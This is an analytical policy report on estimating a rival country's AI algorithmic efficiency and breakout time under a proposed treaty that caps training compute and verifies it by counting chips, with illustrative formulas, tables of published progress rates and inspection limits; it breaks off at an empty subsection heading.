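# Estimating a rival's algorithmic efficiency under a treaty that counts AI chips

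## What inspectors can count and how it enters a breakout estimate

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose models. Developers build each one by running very large calculations on thousands of accelerators, which are processors designed for AI work. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the size of these calculations, and most of the proposals would check compliance by monitoring the chips. Inspectors would collect declarations of chip stocks, visit data centres and track new chips from the factory to the server hall. This report calls these checks chip-counting verification.

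A chip count measures how much computing a country can do. How capable its models are also depends on the training recipe, meaning the architecture, data, optimisation and post-training methods, and recipes differ a lot. A government relying on a treaty that counts chips would therefore need an analyst to estimate how much capability a rival gets from each unit of computing, which inspectors cannot count. The analyst would use that estimate to calculate a breakout time, the time the rival would need to reach a prohibited capability after deciding to break the limit. Nobody has signed a treaty of this kind, so the worked figures below rest on stated assumptions and are labelled "illustrative".

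### Why a limit on compute is only a partial limit on capability

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit a body of data. This takes arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. More compute lets a developer train a larger model, train on more data, or both. A developer can also get a stronger model from the same compute by using a better architecture, which improves the model more per operation, or cleaner or better-chosen data, which gives the model more to learn from per page.

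This happens in practice with models that different firms release at about the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on one capability scale, cites GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. An inspector who knew only the training compute of each model would have wrongly ranked Grok 4 as more capable.

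A treaty would count chips mostly because they can be counted, whereas an algorithm is a few pages of text or code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed draft treaty so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that verification is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. They also accept that capability would still rise through better algorithms if the treaty limited only compute. On the trend they rely on, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so their draft restricts some research as well.

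### What the inspectors would check

A breakout estimate starts with an inventory of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that governments could begin immediately. Each country declares its data centres, international inspectors visit and count the chips, and cameras then monitor whether the declared chips stay in place. In a higher-tech version, each chip's location would be verified by having it answer signals from servers around the world, since the response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. This would require better chip security than exists now, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

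AI chips come in many models and generations, so inspectors need a common unit. An H100-equivalent expresses any stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

New chips are easier to count than existing ones because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of eight verification proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and that halting production is a workable last resort. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in the world, the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million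 to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish which building it is in, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips.

Power and cooling help inspectors find undeclared sites above a certain size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that on the roof of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the site fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge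 that this figure rests on a single piece of open research, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is trying, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records have the same problem. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, few enough that investigators could check them all. Above 0.1 megawatts the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, not counting refrigerated warehouses and crypto mines, whose electricity demand is equally flat.

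Finally, inspectors need to know what the declared chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could re-run samples of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also throttle the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough bandwidth to serve users with text but not enough to train a large model across the groups. Some chip-hours will always remain unexplained. If a country declares 400,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-hours (illustrative figures), the unexplained 5% is equivalent to 20,000 chips working full time.

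### Where the proposals draw the line

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a numerical threshold. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The remaining four proposals cover verification methods and don't set a threshold.

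| Proposal | Training runs prohibited above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | prohibition above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 |
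| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | prohibition above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 |

The strictest and loosest prohibitions on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Their limit would have forbidden both, while the limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would allow a run some 200 times larger. The proposals differ partly because each group weighs the risk differently and partly because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and give it as their reason for setting a low limit.

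The choice of threshold also affects inspection. A ban at 10^27 FLOP concerns a few enormous sites. A ban at 10^24 FLOP with monitoring from 10^22 reaches down to clusters of 17 chips, which are far too small for satellites to detect, so it has to rely on tracking individual chips.

Governments are not negotiating over any of these numbers. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 on a communication channel for AI incidents and a bilateral AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks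 contains this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two sides announced no limit on compute. That same week, Washington moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told reporters beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

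### From chips to days

Suppose such a treaty did exist, and the inspectors had done their work. The analyst begins with a product of four numbers:

physical compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data, memory and each other.

The recipe comes in through the efficiency multiplier, written *a*: how many times less compute a recipe needs than a stated reference recipe to reach the same capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the same quantity formally as a "compute-equivalent gain". Take a reference method A and a second method A′. If A′ with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as A does with C FLOP, then f(C) is the gain. With *a* in hand,

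effective compute = *a* × physical compute

and effective compute is the quantity that tracks capability. A recipe with *a* = 3 gets out of 10^25 FLOP what the reference recipe gets out of 3 × 10^25.

The dependence on C in f(C) is easy to overlook. Some improvements help more at large scale than at small scale, so a recipe may have one multiplier at 10^22 FLOP and a bigger one at 10^26. A colleague can't check an analyst's "*a* = 3" unless the analyst also names the reference recipe and the scale.

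Now let E* stand for the effective compute that the prohibited capability requires, and R for the physical FLOP that the rival's chips deliver per day. The breakout time is

T = E* / (*a* × R)

E* and *a* use the same reference recipe. If one analyst bases E* on American models from 2026 and another measures *a* relative to models from 2023, dividing E* by *a* gives a meaningless result.

Suppose a rival has 20,000 H100-equivalents. Rounding each chip's speed to 10^15 FLOP per second gives a combined peak of 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the stock delivers 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so R is about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP per day. Let the target E* be 5 × 10^26.

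| Efficiency multiplier *a* | Physical FLOP the rival needs | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | about 723 days |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^26 | about 241 days |
| 10 | 5 × 10^25 | about 72 days |

The chip count, power bill, satellite pictures and customs records are identical in all three rows. A breakout time of two years calls for a very different policy from one of ten weeks, and the analyst cannot tell from the inspectors' file which applies.

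In the formula, *a* and R affect T in the same way, so underestimating *a* by a factor of three has the same effect as missing 40,000 chips beyond the 20,000 on the list. No government would accept an inspection system that missed two chips in every three, but an equally large error about the recipe could go unnoticed even if nobody had broken a rule or hidden anything.

The 723 days at *a* = 1 are close to the longest anyone would attempt. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which models evaders who train across scattered sites, assumes a practical ceiling of 740 days for developing a model. The reasoning for such ceilings is that a very long run loses to a shorter one that starts later with faster chips, better methods and more money. A treaty that slows growth in all three gives a cheat less reason to wait, which makes long runs more attractive. In the example,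 the rival's plan is barely worth starting at *a* = 1 but practical at *a* = 3.

The same arithmetic gives the time a stock of this size would need to reach the proposed caps. The 20,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half and 10^25 in about two weeks, but would need four years for 10^27. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take around five years to reach 10^24. The multiplier doesn't change these times, because the caps are in physical FLOP, but it does affect how capable the model is when the run reaches the cap.

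R need not stay still either. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a pause in which both sides stop advancing their models while their stocks of chips keep growing, and finds that the time a trailing country needs to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later, though the gap in capability has not moved. His calibration is illustrative, and so is its assumption that compute doubles every six months. Carrying that assumption into the 20,000-chip case, with growth continuing during the breakout itself, changes the formula to

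T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × E* / (*a* × R₀))

where R₀ is the daily compute at the start and g the daily growth rate, about 0.0038. The three breakout times become 348, 171 and 64 days. Growth cuts the slow case by more than half and hardly touches the fast one, which is over before many new chips arrive.

### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

So far the example has not said whose eyes the 20,000 chips are under, and the answer changes what the analyst is unsure about.

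In an open breakout, the state withdraws from the treaty, expels the inspectors and uses its declared chips for the breakout run. Other governments know this at once, and they know R fairly well because inspectors have counted the chips. But R may be very large. If the rival has declared 400,000 H100-equivalents and can run them as one machine at 40% utilisation (again illustrative), the breakout time is 36 days at *a* = 1, 12 days at *a* = 3 and under four days at *a* = 10. At that point, debugging the run would take longer than the run itself, so compute is no longer the bottleneck and the formula is nearly useless as a forecast.

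Scher and colleagues discuss this weakness in their own scheme. Methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and a treaty that lets parties keep their existing chips may leave others little time to react. They note that if the parties decommissioned the chips and the chip factories, a breakout might take a decade or more. They choose to keep the chips anyway so that people can continue using today's models, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the treaty.

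A covert project uses chips not declared to inspectors, so R has to be estimated too, and an error in R multiplies the error in *a*. The stock is likely to be much smaller than a declared one, since the builders have to get the chips past supply-chain controls and keep their sites hidden. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists smuggling and the legitimate spread of chips to more countries as trends that would make it impossible to rule out large untracked stocks. It also lists advances in distributed training, which lets many small sites work on one model. A satellite could notice twenty thousand H100-equivalents in one place if nobody hid them, but a determined state might succeed in hiding them.

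A secret run is under way before other governments find it, so their response window is only the part of the breakout time left after they detect the violation. If an intelligence service discovers the 20,000-chip site on day 100, the window is 623 days at *a* = 1 and 141 days at *a* = 3. At *a* = 10, the run finished four weeks before the discovery. Gan's model also subtracts an implementation delay, since governments rarely act on the day they learn of a violation.

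Diverting declared chips while the treaty is still in force falls between the two cases. Inspectors know which chips exist and where they are, but the declared work is false. The relevant R here is the compute that the accounting leaves unexplained, and inspectors can reduce it by verifying more chip-hours.

### Utilisation and the recipe

A developer can get more out of the same chips in two ways, which analysts can easily confuse. It can raise R through higher utilisation, keeping the chips busier so that they perform more operations per day, or it can raise *a* through a better recipe that gets more capability from each operation. A news report that a laboratory has "doubled its training efficiency" could mean either.

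Inspectors can estimate utilisation to some extent, because a working chip draws more power than an idle one and the traffic between machines has patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubt that external measurements such as power draw would be enough to classify a job if a state wants to deceive inspectors, since it can manipulate its power draw. They think classification could become feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to code. Inspectors could measure a declared job's speed directly by re-running part of it on identical chips.

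More important, utilisation compares actual throughput with the manufacturer's stated peak, so it cannot exceed 100%. If the analyst in the example knew nothing about the rival's engineers and assumed perfect utilisation instead of 40%, the breakout time at *a* = 1 would fall from 723 days to 289, a factor of 2.5. That is the worst case for utilisation, and no real run comes close to it. However, a run that uses 8-bit numbers can exceed the "peak" that the unit assumes, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the count is therefore the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total operations in the format used.

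The algorithmic efficiency multiplier has no such ceiling, and inspectors can't measure it on site. Two training runs can use the same chips for the same number of hours, at the same utilisation and power, and perform the same number of FLOP, yet one can produce a much better model because its developer chose the data more carefully or found a better architecture. Power meters, thermal cameras and chip registers can't detect this difference because they don't show what the operations compute.

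Keeping R and *a* separate also guards against counting a gain twice. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), an essay on how to measure the efficiency of AI hardware and software, warns that without a fixed anchor, every engineering gain could be absorbed into a new definition of compute. If an analyst learns that the rival now trains a given model in half the chip-days, this doubles only R if the whole gain came from better networking, or only *a* if it came from a new optimiser. Entering the gain in both would make the estimated breakout time half as long as it should be.

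### What the formula leaves out

T = E* / (*a* × R) gives the length of one training run that succeeds on the first try, on chips used for nothing else. A real project would differ in several ways, some of which would lengthen the time and others shorten it.

Before a large run, a developer has to settle on the architecture, assemble the data and test the software. Adding an illustrative, fixed 90 days for this research raises the estimates from 723, 241 and 72 days to 813, 331 and 162, so the tenfold spread in *a* now produces only a fivefold spread in time. For a highly efficient rival, preparation is the larger part of the breakout. A careful state would do as much of it as possible before breaking any rule, using small runs that the treaty permits.

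Experiments also use chips, so a rival that still has to discover its recipe needs more of them than the formula implies. One that already has the recipe, or has copied it, needs few beyond those for the run itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations and found that the FLOP spent on the experiments behind them had grown about 2.5-fold a year. Nine of the 36 needed negligible compute. Some of those nine were faster ways of carrying out mathematically equivalent operations, which mostly belong under utilisation.

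A rival may also use its chips for other work. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into inference, which is running finished models for users. If the rival in the example kept half its chips on other work, every figure in the table would double, to 1,447, 482 and 145 days. A state in a hurry could switch off its commercial services, but whether it would accept losing them is a political judgement. The analyst has to make that judgement openly because it changes the estimate as much as a twofold change in *a* would.

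Post-training, the further training that a developer applies to a model after the main run, can instead shorten the breakout time, because a state that already has a strong model can start from there and skip much of E*. Scher and colleagues set a cap on post-training that is a tenth of the cap on new runs, and apply it to any further training of models made before the treaty. The 20,000 chips would reach the post-training cap in three and a half hours.

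Inference compute affects a model's capability as well as the chip budget. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have built models that perform better when they use more compute on each question. Such a model may fall short of the prohibited level of capability when it answers quickly but pass it with a hundred times more compute per answer. The training compute the rival needs therefore depends partly on how many chips it can spare to run the model afterwards.

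## Setting a starting range from measured rates of algorithmic progress

Inspectors can supply the chip count for the breakout formula, but the analyst has to find the efficiency multiplier *a* elsewhere. Until there is evidence about a particular rival, the best guide is how fast training recipes have improved across the industry. If the reference recipe is two years old and recipes improve threefold a year, a rival that has kept up with the field has *a* = 9. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, though much of it comes from better training data. Published estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measured different things.

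### From a list of models to an annual rate

Most researchers estimate algorithmic progress from models that already exist, because training a 2019 recipe with 2026 amounts of compute to see how far behind it falls would be extremely expensive. They record each model's release date, training compute and some measure of performance, then work out how much less compute later models needed for the same performance.

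Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. Their measure of performance is loss, the size of a model's errors when it predicts the next piece of a text. They begin with a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates loss to the size of the training run:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assume that better recipes make a model behave as if N and D were larger than they are, by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. They fitted the constants and the two growth rates to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using scores on three standard collections of English text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the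 two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold improvement per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

They also tried about 90 variants of the formula. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

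The central figure is fairly stable, but it rests on assumptions that could be wrong. Compute budgets grew as recipes improved over the period, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also treats all developers as equally good at any date. Anson Ho, a lead author, has since called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the evidence. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Using updated data, he also gives the 2024 estimate a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

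### Newer estimates from benchmark scores

Governments would care about what a model can do, and loss on encyclopedia articles is a poor guide to that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore replaces loss with its own capability scale, which draws on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Its equation is

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its recipe. Finding k, the effect of compute alone, takes several models of different sizes that share a recipe. Meta's Llama models supply three such sets of four, and the average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The annual saving in compute is then exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

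The estimate depends on those twelve Llama models. The rate is fourfold with the slope from the Llama 2 set and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1, a difference Ho and his co-authors could not explain. The full range across the three sets is 1 to 50. When they followed the best recipe at each date instead of the most capable model, they estimated a ninefold rate, with a range of 3 to 40.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also led the work on the draft treaty with the strictest cap. Scher worked from benchmark scores instead of scaling laws. He picked a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. He then fitted a line through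 those models to estimate the annual reduction in the compute needed to reach that score. He repeated this at five-point intervals, for models from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, with weights he chose by judgement, was about 60-fold.

The individual lines vary enormously, with a twofold saving a year at a score of 50 and a 30,000-fold saving at 45. Each line passes through at most eight models, so one wrong compute estimate can change its slope a lot. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which had used unusually large amounts of compute to reach their scores. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter conceded the point but added that newer models are more likely to have had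 training aimed at the benchmarks, and that reasoning models owe part of their scores to the extra compute they use per answer.

One pair of models from Alibaba does fit Scher's range. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction a year. Scher's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

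### Why the rates differ

Most of the gap between Ho's 2.7 and Scher's 16 to 60 comes from the difference between frontier progress and catch-up. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. It tends to be quick, because later developers know the goal is attainable, may have read how the first developer reached it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Frontier progress is the improvement in capability a developer can get from a fixed amount of compute when nobody has reached that level before.

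The analyst has to decide which of the two rates applies. The catch-up rate is the right one if the treaty is meant to stop a trailing country from matching models that its rivals already have. The frontier rate is a better guide if the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building something stronger than any existing model, which is the aim of the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training has added a lot since then. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much from it on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. But developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to derive a reliable annual rate for these gains.

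The measured rate also depends on the test. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the study, or about 3.4-fold a year, counting from the middle of the study's first period to the middle of its last. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the same method gave an elevenfold increase, or more than fourfold a year. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics.

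None of these methods can distinguish a better algorithm from cleaner training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe and one public data collection, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together the changes were worth 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two savings would give about 44-fold, so they overlap. Patel and Han tested the models on fairly easy questions and left out synthetic data, so their low total is weak evidence about the frontier. The split is still useful, because an analyst who studied only a rival's architecture might miss most of its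 gains.

Prices provide another kind of evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.22-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This supports the training estimates only loosely, because it measures the cost of running a model rather than the compute needed to train it.

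| Source | What it measures | Fold improvement per year | Interval | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | loss, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 (95%) | 7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | capability of frontier models | 6 | 1–50 | 36 |
| MIRI | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (80%, around a view of 20) | 256–3,600 |
| Mertens and colleagues | shared progress on MMLU-Pro | about 3.4 | none given | 12 |
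| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 (one standard deviation) | 2.5 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | cost of running open models | 3.22 | 1.54–6.75 (90%) | 10 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 100 |

The seven estimates are not fully independent. Ho worked on two of them and wrote the review, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database. An error in that database could distort several rows at once.

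Policy documents mostly give rates near the lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range of two- to sixfold a year from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold as a conservative value but also cites the sixfold estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

### Choosing the range and compounding it

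If nothing else is known about a rival, Ho's range of 2 to 50, centred on 10, is a reasonable starting point. It is one person's judgement, and he warns that it might change from one day to the next. But it includes post-training, and it covers every central estimate in the table except those from the small-scale experiments, which are below it, and Scher's 60, which is above it.

Even a much narrower range widens quickly. The 2024 interval of 1.8 to 6.4 a year compounds to roughly 3 to 40 after two years. If a rival had *a* = 1 when the treaty came into force and has improved at a rate within that interval for two years, the 723-day breakout from the earlier example would now take between 18 and 226 days. The high end of the range is about 3.5 times the low end after one year and nearly 13 times after two. An analyst can limit this widening by switching to a more recent reference recipe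 whenever good evidence about one appears, because the rate then compounds over fewer years.

A fixed cap on compute weakens as fast as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window*, which uses a range of 3 to 60, points out that a threshold has to be lowered once developers can train a dangerous model below it. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 within two years to keep the same limit on capability.

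A rate for the whole field also doesn't show where one developer stands within it. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Models from a single company also differ widely. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times more from its compute than one at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from specialised small models and from training with the help of stronger "teacher" models. Among the highest-scoring models, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance, so the spread probably matters less for a rival that trains at the largest scale.

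### Gains that appear only in large runs

All these rates rest on the assumption that a better recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests that assumption. Gundlach and his co-authors began with very small models, comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for the improvements they had not tested, the total was still below 100, whereas the rate found by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of about 22,000 over the same era.

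Much of the missing gain appeared in larger runs. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, gives a 352-fold saving. Developers had also learned to balance model size against the amount of data, which multiplies the saving by 3.7 at that scale, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6. The total saving is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's total saving is only about 20-fold.

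The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the headline figure relies on extrapolating the trend across another five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data and post-training.

If the finding is right, a rival with few chips gets less from the same architecture than the published multipliers suggest, and the choice of reference recipe matters more. Gundlach et al. compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, with two older designs. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A rival that already has a modern recipe and cannot enlarge its training runs would therefore miss some of the growth in the historical record.

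Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering, by contrast, helps small models most, because a large model has capacity to spare for mediocre text. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of smaller models appeared more efficient, but the difference was not statistically significant. A small covert project might gain little from new architectures but a lot from better data, so the analyst shouldn't assume it is inefficient just because it is small.

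### Whether recipes would keep improving under a cap

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers under a cap could not get the gains that appear only in larger runs, and they would struggle to discover methods that work only at scale. Small experiments also overstate some methods' value. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

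*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of the bottleneck as an equation:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help as long as A is smaller than T. Once A catches up, further improvement adds nothing until T rises, so a cap that held T fixed would eventually stop progress altogether. But the paper also offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because compute was growing and those were the methods worth looking for. A lasting cap would give them a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and the existing record can't show how many there are to find.

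Other evidence also counts against a hard bottleneck. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale. Some known innovations needed almost no compute to develop. The proposed caps also leave plenty of compute for experiments. A single run at 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, uses as much compute as 100,000 of the largest runs by Patel and Han. Such a cap prevents the large runs that would confirm small-scale results, so the dispute is about how often those results hold at larger scale.

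AI systems that do research make a slowdown less likely. The draft treaties mostly let countries keep running their existing models, and *The Closing Window* warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, in which case restricting human researchers would achieve much less. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could improve training data by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

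How far AI researchers could accelerate algorithmic progress depends on the returns to research, or how much efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each improvement in the AI researchers leads to a larger one and progress accelerates, but if it less than doubles, the effect fades. Published estimates include values both above and below a doubling. Ho thinks they contain two opposing errors. Some assume progress of only threefold a year, which biases the estimated returns downward, and nearly all ignore the contribution of larger training runs, which biases them upward. He expects compute to be a serious bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance to a gain of roughly 100,000-fold in one year.

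The evidence doesn't support assuming that algorithmic efficiency stays constant under a cap. An analyst could reasonably assume that it improves threefold a year if the cap slows research and tenfold a year, Ho's central guess, if it doesn't.

### Breakout time when efficiency is growing

Let a₀ be the multiplier on the day the breakout begins and g the daily rate at which it grows. On day t the rival adds a₀ × e^(gt) × R of effective compute. Adding up the days until the total reaches E* gives

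T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × E* / (a₀ × R))

This has the same form as the formula for growing chip stocks. Threefold growth a year gives g = ln 3 / 365, or about 0.0030, and tenfold growth gives about 0.0063. The illustrative breakout times below, in days, use the 20,000 chips and the target from the earlier example.

| Multiplier at the start | No growth | 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
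|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 723 | 455 | 384 | 272 | 202 |
| 3 | 241 | 199 | 181 | 147 | 119 |
| 10 | 72 | 68 | 65 | 60 | 54 |

As with growing chip stocks, efficiency growth during the breakout matters mainly for an inefficient rival, and growth in the years before the breakout matters more. If the rival had *a* = 1 when the treaty began and breaks out two years later, the breakout takes 72 days if efficiency grows threefold a year and 7 days if it grows tenfold. When chip stocks grow as well, the two exponential growth rates add. With compute doubling every six months and efficiency tripling each year, the 723-day case falls to 261 days.

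The formula is optimistic for the rival because it assumes that every improvement can go straight into a run already under way. A developer can often change the data partway through, but a new architecture usually means starting again. A rival that had to fix its recipe at the start would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before it began. If it waits s days, the total time is s + 723 × e^(−gs) days, which is shortest when the run lasts 1/g days. At threefold a year, the rival would wait 259 days and train for 332, or 591 in all. At tenfold, it would wait 241 days and train for 159, or about 399 in all. A real project would probably fall between these totals and the corresponding 384 and 272 days in the table. During the wait, the chips could sit idle, with no power draw or waste heat to reveal the site.

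## Working out efficiency from published training details

A field-wide rate gives the analyst only a starting range, which the analyst can start to narrow for one rival by using what that rival has published. A developer that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) and a technical report often reveals enough to estimate the training compute. If the model is as capable as a reference model, dividing the reference model's training compute by that estimate gives the efficiency multiplier.

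### The rule for training compute

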